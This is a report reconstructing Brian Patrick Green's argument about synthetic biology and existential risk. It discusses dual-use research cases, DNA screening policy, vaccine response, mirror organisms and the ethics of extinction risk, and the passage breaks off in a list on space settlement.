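# Brian Patrick Green's "Little Prevention, Less Cure": synthetic biology and existential risk

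## What is the paper, and what problem does it address?

"Little Prevention, Less Cure" is a paper by Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who has a degree in genetics and a doctorate in ethics. It is about synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, and the possibility that an engineered organism could cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction.

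No open copy of "Little Prevention, Less Cure" has been found, so this report reconstructs its argument from the title and from Green's other writing on the same dangers. The paper's date and intended audience are unconfirmed, and it is not on Santa Clara University's online list of Green's works, which covers 2000 to 2016. The closest of his dated works is *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics* (2016), a conference paper that proposes three strategies for reducing such risks.

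The title plays on a proverb that Grant, in *Singing the Praises of Prevention*, credits to Benjamin Franklin: "An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure." The proverb assumes that both are available and recommends prevention because it takes less effort. Anyone who neglects prevention can still turn to a cure. On its plainest reading, Green's title means that humanity has little prevention and even less cure. Prevention here means measures that stop anyone from making or releasing a harmful organism, and cure, or remedy, means measures that limit or repair the harm after a release.

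The title "Little Prevention, Less Cure" does not explain why prevention is so scarce. The nature of biology and the way knowledge of it spreads may mean that little can be done, which would be a reason to prepare for the worst. Or institutions may have neglected a good deal that they could do, which would be a reason to start doing it. Green leans towards the second explanation in his later writing. In *Risk* (2017), an essay for his university's magazine, he wrote that there are "many steps that we can take" against catastrophic risks, beginning with education and political organisation. He thought the technical work was hard and the ethical and political work harder.

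### Green's route to the subject

Green finished his genetics degree at the University of California, Davis, in 2000. The earliest item on his university's list, from the same year, is a study with seven co-authors that used two variants of the blood protein albumin as clues to the prehistory of the Americas. He taught high school in the Marshall Islands as a Jesuit volunteer from summer 2001 to summer 2003. He then studied at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, completing a master's degree in 2006 and a doctorate in ethics and social theory in 2013, according to bepress' *About Brian Patrick Green*. He now directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and teaches the ethics of AI and of space exploration to graduate engineers.

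Green gives most weight to his two years in the Pacific. After the Second World War, the United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, including the first hydrogen bombs. Green recounts that the explosions vaporised entire islands and that the fallout caused radiation sickness, birth defects and cancers among people living nearby. Large areas are still uninhabitable. When he taught the history of those tests, the roar of missile interceptors sometimes interrupted the lesson, because the American military still ran a test range on Kwajalein Atoll. The sea also threatened the islands, though more slowly. They stand less than six feet above it on average, and by 2017 high waves were flooding them regularly. Green expected many of them to become uninhabitable within decades.

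Green argues from the two cases that good intentions don't prevent danger. People meant well by nuclear energy and fossil fuels, but the danger came anyway: "Becoming collectively so dangerous was never any one person's intent." The essay does not mention synthetic biology by name, though it lists bioweapons among the coming man-made catastrophes and says that Green's engineering students discuss bioterrorism and the "democratization of biotechnology". Still, the islands fit the paper's title rather well, since nobody prevented the harm and, seventy years later, nobody has found a cure for much of it. But they are an example of ruin on the scale of a small nation, and Green would need a separate argument to get from there to human extinction.

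Green's wider view of technology is that people were once restrained by their weakness and must now learn to restrain themselves through judgment. He repeats the point in every engineering ethics course he teaches, and has since applied it to AI in a statement for the Future of Life Institute. His *Technology Ethics* illustrates it with examples from medicine and war. Doctors didn't need criteria for brain death until machines could keep a body's blood circulating, and governments didn't have to think about avoiding a civilisation-ending war until they could fight one. The essay also mentions synthetic biology, but as a power to alter people, perhaps even human nature, which is a separate worry from extinction.

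Green also draws on Catholic history. He reads the Church's record on technology as a long attempt to limit the tools that harm life and promote the ones that serve it. His example is the Second Lateran Council of 1139, which tried to ban the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians. He admits that the ban failed but credits it with an idea that survives in the modern treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

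### Synthetic biology, dual use and the two kinds of risk

Synthetic biology aims to "make biology easier to engineer", a phrase Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris quote as the field's own ambition in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). Earlier genetic engineers mostly moved existing genes from one organism to another. Synthetic biologists also design new sequences, and they can obtain genetic material from a sequence stored on a computer, without a natural sample to copy. The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* describes this as a move from reading genes to writing them.

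The World Economic Forum's *Error or terror* (2015) starts with risks of synthetic biology that are not catastrophic. Yeast can already make morphine, so it is easy to imagine new ways of making illegal drugs. A cheap synthetic substitute for vetiver, a valuable export crop, could wipe out the income of the farmers who grow it. Someone might learn a person's medical secrets from a stolen hair. Analysts worry most, though, that a synthetic organism could do harm in nature, "whether by error or terror", meaning through a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. A chemical spill can only thin out as it spreads, but an organism can multiply in the right conditions, so a tiny release can grow into a very large one.

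Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Taken literally, that covers most of biology, since nearly anything a scientist learns about how a disease works could help someone trying to spread it. Regulators have therefore defined a smaller class, "dual-use research of concern". The definition reproduced in the book chapter *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* requires that a reasonable person could anticipate the misuse on current understanding, and that the results could be directly misapplied to harm health, crops, animals or the environment. The researcher's intentions are not part of the definition, so a well-meaning vaccine scientist can do research of concern. The cases that caused the most alarm all involved well-meaning researchers.

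Green also distinguishes global catastrophic risks, which threaten to devastate large areas of the Earth's surface, from existential risks, which threaten human extinction. He counts at least ten natural sources of global catastrophe, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, and expects at least ten man-made sources in the near future.

Other writers define existential and catastrophic risk differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which shaped the field, includes any outcome in which intelligent life survives but loses most of its potential for good, such as a world tyranny that never ends. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) defines catastrophe by the harm done to civilisation, and some authors set a threshold in deaths, commonly a tenth of the world's population. Green uses the area devastated,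 which suits bombs and rising seas better than disease, because a pandemic could kill billions without damaging a single building. He still counts pandemics as catastrophic risks, so he probably didn't mean his definition as literally as he worded it.

Green's narrow sense of "existential" helpfully gives the word "cure" a clear limit. Survivors of a catastrophe can treat the sick and rebuild, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. In his 2016 paper, Green therefore treats extinction as an infinite loss to be weighed against finite benefits.

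### Poliovirus, the 1918 influenza and H5N1

By the mid-2010s, three pieces of work had come to exemplify the danger. In the first, announced in August 2002, the virologist Eckard Wimmer and his team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made live, infectious poliovirus using its published genome sequence. The work took several months, according to The New Atlantis' *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology*. Wimmer defended it as a demonstration of what had become possible. The result mattered mainly for what it implied about other viruses, since most people in rich countries are vaccinated against polio. If a team could build a virus from its genome sequence, then eliminating it from nature or locking up the last samples no longer guaranteed its absence.

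Governments reacted calmly to the experiment. The *Prologue to the Blog Series "Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology"* traces the response at the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and finds little mention of the experiment there for at least five years. Some submissions discussed synthetic biology without mentioning it. The experiment had more effect in the United States, where it helped to prompt an influential report. The calm was partly justified, since only a skilled and well-funded laboratory could have done the work in 2002, but observers worried that such work was becoming easier. A year later, a team at the Venter Institute took just two weeks to build a virus that infects only bacteria.

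In the second case, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. The virus had killed at least 50 million people in less than two years, and the Genetic Literacy Project's *Promise and peril of synthetic biology* (2013) explains that the scientists wanted to know which genes had made it so deadly. The answer could help health authorities recognise a dangerous new strain early. A federal advisory board reviewed the work before publication and let it go ahead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, neither known for opposing technology in general, objected in The New York Times that publishing the genome was a serious mistake.

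The third and loudest dispute was over research on H5N1, a bird influenza that kills a large share of the people known to have caught it but seldom passes from one person to another. Two groups, in the United States and the Netherlands, altered the virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to find out whether this could happen in nature and which mutations would be the warning signs, according to a discussion paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals leave out the details. No such board had asked for that before in the life sciences. In January 2012 influenza researchers declared a voluntary pause in the work, which lasted about a year. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised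 manuscripts, though it was divided over one of the two. Both papers appeared in full by that summer.

Wimmer's team and the CDC had copied natural viruses, whereas the H5N1 groups gave a virus an ability it had not been known to have. Their work better supports an argument about extinction, because no natural disease has ever come close to killing everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that synthetic biology could let others repeat the H5N1 work in places with weaker safety systems and less experience. It does not fault the original laboratories, which it ranks among the best in the world. In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for research of this kind on influenza and two other respiratory viruses, pending a review.

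Nobody is known to have fallen ill from any of these experiments, and in every case the people involved were experts working openly for public health or science. The experiments are evidence of what skilled laboratories could do, but much weaker evidence of what a terrorist could do, and the public argument of those years was largely about that difference. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu took the alarmed side in *Master the new loom before life's tapestry unravels at our hands*, published in Times Higher Education in April 2012. He wrote that only a handful of people had the capacity to destroy the world in the 1950s and 1960s, and that biology would soon give it to many. A reply in the same publication called the article "surprisingly hysterical" and complained of bioethicists who build their arguments on doomsday scenarios.

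Biosecurity specialists had more technical doubts. In February 2014, a workshop at King's College London discussed the question "How Scared Should We Be?", which became the subtitle of the report by Jefferson and colleagues. They challenged the idea that synthetic biology would "deskill" the life sciences, so that making a weapon would no longer take years of training and practice.

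## Why would prevention be weak and remedy weaker, and is that right?

The dispute over deskilling matters to Green because the claim in his title is hard to defend unless more people are becoming able to do harm. "Little Prevention, Less Cure" gives only the conclusion of the argument below. Some of the support comes from Green's other writings, and the rest is reconstruction.

1. The skills and tools for engineering organisms are spreading to more people. This is a reconstruction, though Green comes close to it when he writes of the "democratization of biotechnology" in his 2017 essay.
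2. The more people can make a dangerous organism, the likelier it is that one of them will release it, and no authority can watch them all. This is a reconstruction.
3. Organisms reproduce after release, so nobody can call them back. This is a reconstruction.
4. Vaccines and drugs take time to develop, and a disease spreads in the meantime. This is a reconstruction.
5. Nobody can repair an extinction. This is Green's own view: in his 2016 paper Green calls extinction "an infinite loss".

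Conclusion: humanity has little prevention against an engineered organism and even less cure, as the title has it.

The claim that skills are spreading is well supported as a description of synthetic biologists' aims. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr's *What rough beast?* describes a field that aims to let "a larger pool of people" modify living things, faster and at lower cost.

### Ten actors and a thousand

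Prevention might fail as more people become able to make a dangerous organism. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person has a 0.1% chance of causing a release in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release among *n* people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% a year for ten people and 63% for a thousand, even though no one in the larger group is more careless or malicious. To get the risk back to 1%, a government would have to make each of the thousand people a hundred times less likely to cause a release.

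The example depends on assumptions that may not hold. It gives everyone an equal chance of causing a release, which exaggerates the danger if the thousandth person to enter the field is far less able than the tenth. It also treats people as independent, which they are not if they all buy from the same few suppliers. A check at the supplier that stopped half of all releases would cut the yearly chance of a release from 63% to 39%, and one that stopped nine-tenths would cut it to under 10%, without anyone having to monitor a thousand laboratories. These figures also overstate the chance of a catastrophe, since most releases would not become one.

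### Is a dangerous organism really within reach?

At the 2014 King's College workshop, the main objection to alarm was the need for tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down. Speakers pointed to the failures of past weapons programmes, including some run by wealthy states. Jefferson and colleagues report that the speakers gave three reasons: organisms behave unpredictably, production is hard to scale up, and each stage needs different specialists who have to work well together. Even in the 2002 poliovirus experiment, some techniques still depended on craft skill. If tacit knowledge matters this much, the number of capable actors grows much more slowly than the number of people who can read a genome online.

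Some synthetic biologists at the workshop replied that standard parts and reliable protocols would make barriers of tacit skill irrelevant. Others doubted it, since aircraft engineers also have standard parts and still need large teams and expensive machinery. Another comparison was with IKEA, which depends less on master craftsmen than Chippendale did, though not just anyone can run an IKEA factory. The best reply to the tacit-skill objection is the more modest claim that synthetic biology may make the work easier, though still hard, and so the trend deserves watching.

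Expert laboratories, such as the two behind the H5N1 dispute, already have the tacit skill, and they can still have accidents. The need for that skill has been a real obstacle for governments, as their failures show, but it has not kept them from trying. Millett and Snyder-Beattie find in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that at least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the last century, and that the Soviet programme developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. The objection therefore weakens the case about lone terrorists a good deal, but the wider case less.

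In *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, the bioethicist Søren Holm (2017) thinks that his colleagues have repeated one argument since the 1970s: some people want mass destruction, and a new technology will make a biological attack easier, cheaper and simpler to hide, so such an attack is likely. Holm accepts that such people exist but doubts the claims about ease, cost and secrecy. In his view, they rest on an almost mythical "biohacker" who completes every stage alone in a garage without falling ill or arousing suspicion. Real attackers have been less capable. In 1993, for example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with anthrax and failed so completely that the police learned of the attempt only two years later, while investigating the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo metro.

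Holm's most original objection is that a smaller attack would probably come first and make a global catastrophe harder to carry out. An attack that killed a million people would be by far the worst in the history of terrorism, yet it would fall far short of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the world's population. Governments would respond with drastic controls, making a second attack much harder. Anyone who predicts catastrophe must therefore assume that terrorists will go from failure to global disaster with no major attack in between, which Holm calls possible but "not very likely".

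The objection's weak point is its assumption that harm grows in steps. Because a contagious organism multiplies by itself, the first successful release could also be the worst. Accidents don't require a malicious actor. Controls are also far from certain to reduce the danger. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the United States spent heavily on biodefence. According to a presentation at the King's workshop, this multiplied the number of laboratories and people working on dangerous pathogens. In the terms of the invented example, the government responded to an attack by adding capable actors. Holm is more convincing when he asks for evidence of likelihood before anyone accepts intrusive surveillance.

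### Screening orders for DNA

Since those debates, governments have begun to act on the sale of synthetic DNA, which many users of synthetic biology buy. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy for researchers with federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the screening tools. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

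The new US rules on synthetic DNA exempt privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Bills before both houses of Congress could close that gap, and NTI, a security organisation, wants legislators to merge them into one law covering every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports what specialists told *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only in the United States and that benchtop machines already in use can still be misused. She added that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it.

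Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. The paper also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

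If those goals were met, every release required an order, and bad orders were spread evenly among suppliers, screening would stop roughly 72% of those orders. In the invented example, the yearly chance of a release by any of the thousand actors would then fall from 63% to 24%. The true gain might be smaller because a determined attacker would look for suppliers that don't screen. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers those are. Prevention on this scale would be partial and late, but calling it "little" seems too pessimistic.

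### What counts as a cure?

Green's title has two parts, but later researchers have found it useful to divide the defences against extinction into three. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call them prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction from a given threat is then a product:

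p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With invented values of 10%, 10% and 1%, the product is 0.01%. Halving any one of them halves the product, so a planner should ask which is easiest to halve.

If response is almost hopeless, as Green's title suggests, *g* is close to 100% and very hard to halve, so money would do more good in prevention and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make that argument about large asteroids. For most threats, they recommend spending on all three defences if the budget is large, because the cheapest improvements in each run out. They expect response to matter a great deal in epidemics, which start small and give people several chances to intervene, though a disease with a long incubation period could spread widely before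 anyone noticed it.

"Cure" in Green's title could cover both response and resilience, and the difference matters for extinction. To cause human extinction, even an untreatable disease would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples, and then kill all of them or leave too few to recover. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after contact with European diseases, and even that loss, about the worst in the human record, left survivors. So the failure of medicine doesn't by itself imply human extinction, and the reconstructed argument needs a further premise to explain why nobody would survive.

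Vaccine development, one part of the response to an outbreak, has become faster since Green's 2016 paper. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the British regulator had authorised a vaccine by early December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, the usual comparison, took about four years. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set a target of developing a vaccine against the next new disease within 100 days.

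An outbreak that started with one case and doubled every week would reach about 16,000 cases after 14 weeks, roughly the 100 days of the target. It would pass the number of people on Earth after 33 weeks, well before a vaccine that took eleven months. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or keep apart, and because COVID-19 did too, the vaccines arrived in time to save many lives. But by official counts about 1.5 million people had died before the first authorisation, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccine makers had also spent years studying related coronaviruses, a head start they might not have against a novel organism.

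The institutions around the vaccines have not kept pace. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". Others are more hopeful about repairing it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives detection, response and resilience their own chapters alongside prevention, and Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness however the next pandemic starts. Cures are slow partly because of biology, but a good part of the delay results from choices.

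### Mirror organisms

The best example for Green's pessimism about cures is the mirror organism, which does not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life could come in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one of them. A mirror organism would be built from the reversed forms. Biologists fear that immune systems, which work by recognising molecular shapes, would largely fail to detect it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning from 38 scientists about the danger to living things. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute has said that nearly everyone thinks making such life is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

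Remedy would be weakest against mirror organisms, because most medicine relies on help from the patient's own immune system. But prevention has an unusually good chance, because nobody can make a mirror organism yet and many of the people best placed to change that are raising the alarm. Some of them want to ban the research or restrict it heavily, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. Even with agreement on the goal, a rule is still hard to write. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and may lead to useful medicines, so scientists have to decide how far towards a whole organism anyone may go.

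### Is extinction an infinite loss?

Anyone who puts Green's finite benefits and infinite loss into an ordinary calculation gets a strange result. Let *B* be the benefit of a technology, *p* the chance that it causes extinction and *L* the size of that loss. The expected value is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

If *L* is infinite, the answer is minus infinity for every *p* above zero. A chance of one in a trillion is as bad as a chance of one in ten, and no benefit can make up for either. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, presents the choice between using a risky technology and living without it as a real dilemma. With an infinite loss on one side, there is no dilemma because living without the technology is always the better choice.

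Worse, the calculation can't rank two risky options. A laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity and one with a one-in-ten chance both score minus infinity, so there would be no reason to prefer the safer one. Giving up synthetic biology would also score minus infinity, since people would still face asteroids and natural pandemics. Green can't have meant this, because he proposed strategies for reducing risk, and reducing a risk is pointless if every chance above zero is equally bad. He may have meant only that extinction is permanent and beyond compensation, which is reasonable but doesn't require infinity. Or he could tell people to minimise the chance of extinction first and consider benefits only to break a tie. That rule does rank the two laboratories, but it requires giving up any benefit, however great, for the smallest gain in safety.

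Holm argues that the loss is not infinite, because animals also have lives that go well or badly and would fill the space humans left. This reply is weak on its own because he admits that nobody knows how to compare the welfare of different species. A simpler reason to use a finite number is that humanity's future on Earth is limited anyway. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which gives a loss of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.

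With that figure, the size of the probability matters. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 16 billion life-years, and a one-in-ten chance means a loss a hundred thousand times larger, so the safer laboratory is clearly better. Benefits also count again. A hypothetical medical advance worth 50 million life-years would not justify the one-in-a-million risk, but it would justify a one-in-a-billion risk, where the expected loss is 16 million. Most of Green's caution still holds because the loss, though finite, is enormous.

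### How likely is it?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that probability in three ways and warned that the results were rough first guesses. The first was an informal survey at a conference in Oxford. The second, for laboratory research, took an earlier estimate of the yearly chance that an American accident would start a pandemic, doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world. The third, for attacks and wars, extended a pattern in past casualties. Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the pattern holds up to five billion deaths.

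| Method | Assumptions | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants, 2008 | Median answer for an engineered pandemic, by 2100 | 2% |
| Laboratory research | Pandemic chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year; one pandemic in 10,000 ends in extinction | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Pattern in terrorist attacks | One attack a year; a tenth of those killing over five billion end in extinction | 0.014% |
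| Pattern in wars | One war every two years; bioweapons cause a tenth of those killing over five billion, and a tenth of these end in extinction | 0.005% |

The highest estimate is more than ten thousand times the lowest. The survey recorded the opinions of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their one-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and they extended the casualty pattern to attacks far deadlier than any that has occurred. Holm's complaint about missing evidence applies to all these estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that the uncertainty is not reassuring, because a risk that looks tiny on poor evidence could well be larger, and that figures based on the past leave out future advances in biotechnology.

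They also quantify "less cure". They assume that bringing the world's health systems up to minimum international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone trying to end humanity would probably design the disease to defeat medicine. They estimate that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. If future generations count in full, even this weak remedy is a bargain, at between about 12 cents and $1,600 for each year of life saved, depending on the estimate of risk. If the benefits to later generations are heavily discounted, the spending is still worthwhile at the survey's 2% estimate of risk, judged by the standards of health care in rich countries, which commonly accept up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. On the other estimates, the cost rises to between $110,000 and $16 million, and ordinary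 health care becomes the better buy.

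## What duties does Green give researchers and institutions?

In works published from 2014 onwards, Green gives duties to scientists and engineers, their professional societies and the Catholic Church, among others. It is unconfirmed which of these duties he repeats in "Little Prevention, Less Cure".

### From weakness to judgment

In *Are science, technology, and engineering now the most important subjects for ethics?*, Green (2014) answers yes, because the growth of human power forces ethicists to reconsider how people should act. Ethicists must therefore study science and engineering, and scientists and engineers must study ethics "with great diligence" and live by it. Green thinks this fits many engineering societies' stated goal of putting the health, safety and welfare of the public first.

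His line about weakness giving way to judgment rests on a distinction he makes in *What is Technology Ethics?* between the old, involuntary kind of restraint and the new, voluntary kind. He gives his starkest example in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress* (Green 2017), where he writes that killers once had to use their own muscles, whereas a phone call can now start a nuclear war that ends civilisation in half an hour. "We are technically strong, but morally and politically weak," he writes, and he concludes that the world needs better people more than it needs better technology. He doesn't reject power, because good people need it to protect others.

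This is hard to dispute as history, but judgment restrains only the people who use it, whereas weakness restrained everyone, including the malicious. In the earlier invented example, a thousand people each have a 0.1% chance of causing a release in a given year. If an ethics course made 900 of them perfectly safe, the yearly chance of a release would still be almost 10%. Lowering it to 1% would require making 990 of them safe. Green therefore also needs institutions that can restrain people who won't restrain themselves, and he says that dual-use technologies "require careful institutional governance".

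### Keeping risky research within the professions

The first of the three strategies in Green's 2016 paper is to confine the research and development of risky technologies to professional scientists, technologists and engineers. The applications of all three strategies to synthetic biology, here and below, are reconstructions. Suppliers would probably sell synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, only to trained people at recognised institutions. Employers and funders would check a researcher's training before risky work began. These measures would be preventive because fewer people could make a dangerous organism.

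Amateur biologists, who work at home or in shared community laboratories, would lose most from such a rule. The rule also conflicts with the field's aim of letting more people modify living things. Excluding 900 of the thousand people would reduce the danger as much as reforming them only if the 900 were as dangerous as the hundred who stayed, and they probably aren't. Most amateurs lack the tacit knowledge that the most dangerous work requires, while professionals carried out all three of the experiments that caused such alarm, and states staffed their weapons programmes with trained scientists. The better argument for the strategy is that, if the work is getting easier, a government will find it simpler to set entry requirements now than to take equipment away from thousands of people later.

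Advocates of open science have a different complaint, that research depends on free publication. Douglas and Savulescu (2010) argued that the most important issue for ethicists in synthetic biology is the misuse of its knowledge, for example in terrorism or war. They wanted bioethicists to ask what knowledge scientists should seek and share, as well as how they produce it. On that view, restricting who may work in a laboratory does little to prevent misuse if its methods are published. But secrecy can also do harm, since health officials can't use warning signs like those the H5N1 groups were looking for if they have never heard of them. Withholding the method while sharing the warning signs with those officials would meet both concerns in some cases, though in the H5N1 work the mutations were both the warning signs and much of the method.

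Green wants professional societies to play "key roles" in all three strategies. They could write codes of conduct, set training standards and expel members who ignore them. Scientists have organised against such dangers before. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram points to the Doomsday Clock and the founding of Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. The influenza researchers' pause of 2012 is a more recent example, but it was voluntary. A society has no power over anyone who doesn't care about membership, and its members build their careers on the research they would have to judge. Societies therefore look better suited to setting standards than to enforcing them.

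### Steering research towards good uses

Green's second preventive strategy is to direct a technology's development towards good uses and away from risky ones. This duty falls mainly on research funders such as governments, companies and universities, and on scientists when they choose projects. In synthetic biology, a funding agency might pay for vaccines and refuse to pay for experiments that make a pathogen more contagious, as the White House did in 2014.

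Green judges a technology good if it helps people do good and bad if it helps them do evil, following Thomas Aquinas's principle that people should pursue good and avoid evil. This test is easy to apply to a nerve-gas shell, but it doesn't settle the H5N1 dispute, where refusing to do the research might also have led to deaths, so funders need a rule for cases of doubt.

The United States publicly debated such a rule in 2010. That May, the Venter Institute announced the first self-replicating bacterial cell with a completely synthetic genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission for advice. The commission replied in December with the report *New Directions* (2010). Gutmann's *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (2011) sets out the commission's principles, including "prudent vigilance". Under this principle, officials should assess the risks and benefits before the work starts and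 as it continues, without halting the field in the meantime. Critics wanted more than this, and Biopolitical Times' *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology* (2010) called prudent vigilance "a poor substitute for precaution", the principle that people should hold back from a serious danger even if no one has proved it yet.

Vigilance works when people can detect harm early and still undo it, which is true of most synthetic biology. If engineered yeast puts farmers out of business, a government can notice and compensate them. With a contagious organism, people may not get a chance to learn from the first mistake, so precaution makes more sense for the few projects that could produce one. Green is closer to precaution on those projects, since he calls for "great care" with technologies that could cause extinction, but he never proposes giving up the whole field.

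Precaution can also block useful defences. A report for the Convention on Biological Diversity, the United Nations treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, discusses the defensive benefits of synthetic biology alongside its dangers. It cites Stanford's Drew Endy, who says people should consider their net exposure to risk, not only the new risks a technology creates.

This can count against a ban, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the next decade has a 5% chance of a natural pandemic and a 1% chance of an engineered one, and either would kill 20 million people. A research programme would lead to vaccines that halve the deaths from either, while banning the programme would halve the chance of an engineered pandemic. With the programme, the expected number of deaths is 6% of 10 million, or 600,000. With the ban, it is 5.5% of 20 million, or 1.1 million, which is 500,000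 more expected deaths.

Including the risk of extinction can reverse the result. If one engineered pandemic in 10,000 kills everyone, and the vaccines don't help when it does, the programme adds one chance in two million of human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of future life, which makes the expected loss 8 billion life-years. The half a million lives saved, at 40 years each, come to 20 million life-years. Someone who counts future generations in full should support the ban, while someone who counts only the 10 billion people assumed to be alive should oppose it, because for them the added risk amounts to about 5,000 expected deaths. A good part of the disagreement over precaution may be about how much the distant future matters.

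### Preparing for disaster

Green calls the last of the three strategies "defensive adaptation", which means preparing to respond to a disaster and recover from it. Governments, health services and vaccine makers would have to do most of this. For an engineered disease, they would watch for unusual outbreaks, store protective equipment, keep vaccine factories ready and plan how to maintain food and power supplies when many workers are ill. They would do this work in advance, but it counts as remedy because it limits harm only after a release.

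Green's support for adaptation fits awkwardly with the "less cure" of his title, but his argument only requires adaptation to be better than nothing. He argues the same way about climate change in a 2017 essay. Cutting emissions won't stop all of the rise in sea level, he says, so people must also build defences, even if a dam across the Golden Gate would cost tens of billions of dollars. "In the face of oncoming destruction, which pain do we prefer?" he asks. Unlike his other two strategies, adaptation doesn't depend on the good behaviour of whoever causes the disaster, and it also helps against natural pandemics.

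### Why refuges?

If neither prevention nor response can do much, the remaining option in the formula *p* = *c* × *g* × *e* is to lower *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Refuges are meant to do this by keeping some people alive, since recovery requires survivors. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* calls preventing the catastrophe Plan A and surviving it Plan B. Green likewise classes refuges "both on and off of the Earth" as adaptation in his statement for the Future of Life Institute.

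Green had already argued in a February 2016 talk, *Remarks by Brian Green*, that humanity needs a "back-up" away from Earth. He lists synthetic biology among the man-made hazards and calls reducing risks on Earth "absolutely vital", but thinks a back-up is needed because, after decades of effort, "the risks are actually getting worse". Even if a disaster killed 99.99% of all people, he argues, a single self-sustaining settlement there would mean that human achievement had not been for nothing.

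Other writers have proposed refuges underground, in Antarctica and on the ocean, and Green co-wrote a 2017 paper on underwater ones. But in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, Green says that nowhere on Earth is remote enough for some dangers, including synthetic biology. The claim seems too strong for a virus that needs human hosts, since a submarine crew already at sea would avoid exposure for months. It is more plausible for an organism that could live in soil and water and spread without people, as a mirror bacterium might.

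Green also argues that space settlement is a moral duty. He takes the basis of the argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas:

1. Without human beings there would be no morality, since people are the only moral creatures known.
2. Humanity's most fundamental obligation is therefore to avoid extinction.
3. Settling other worlds makes extinction less likely.

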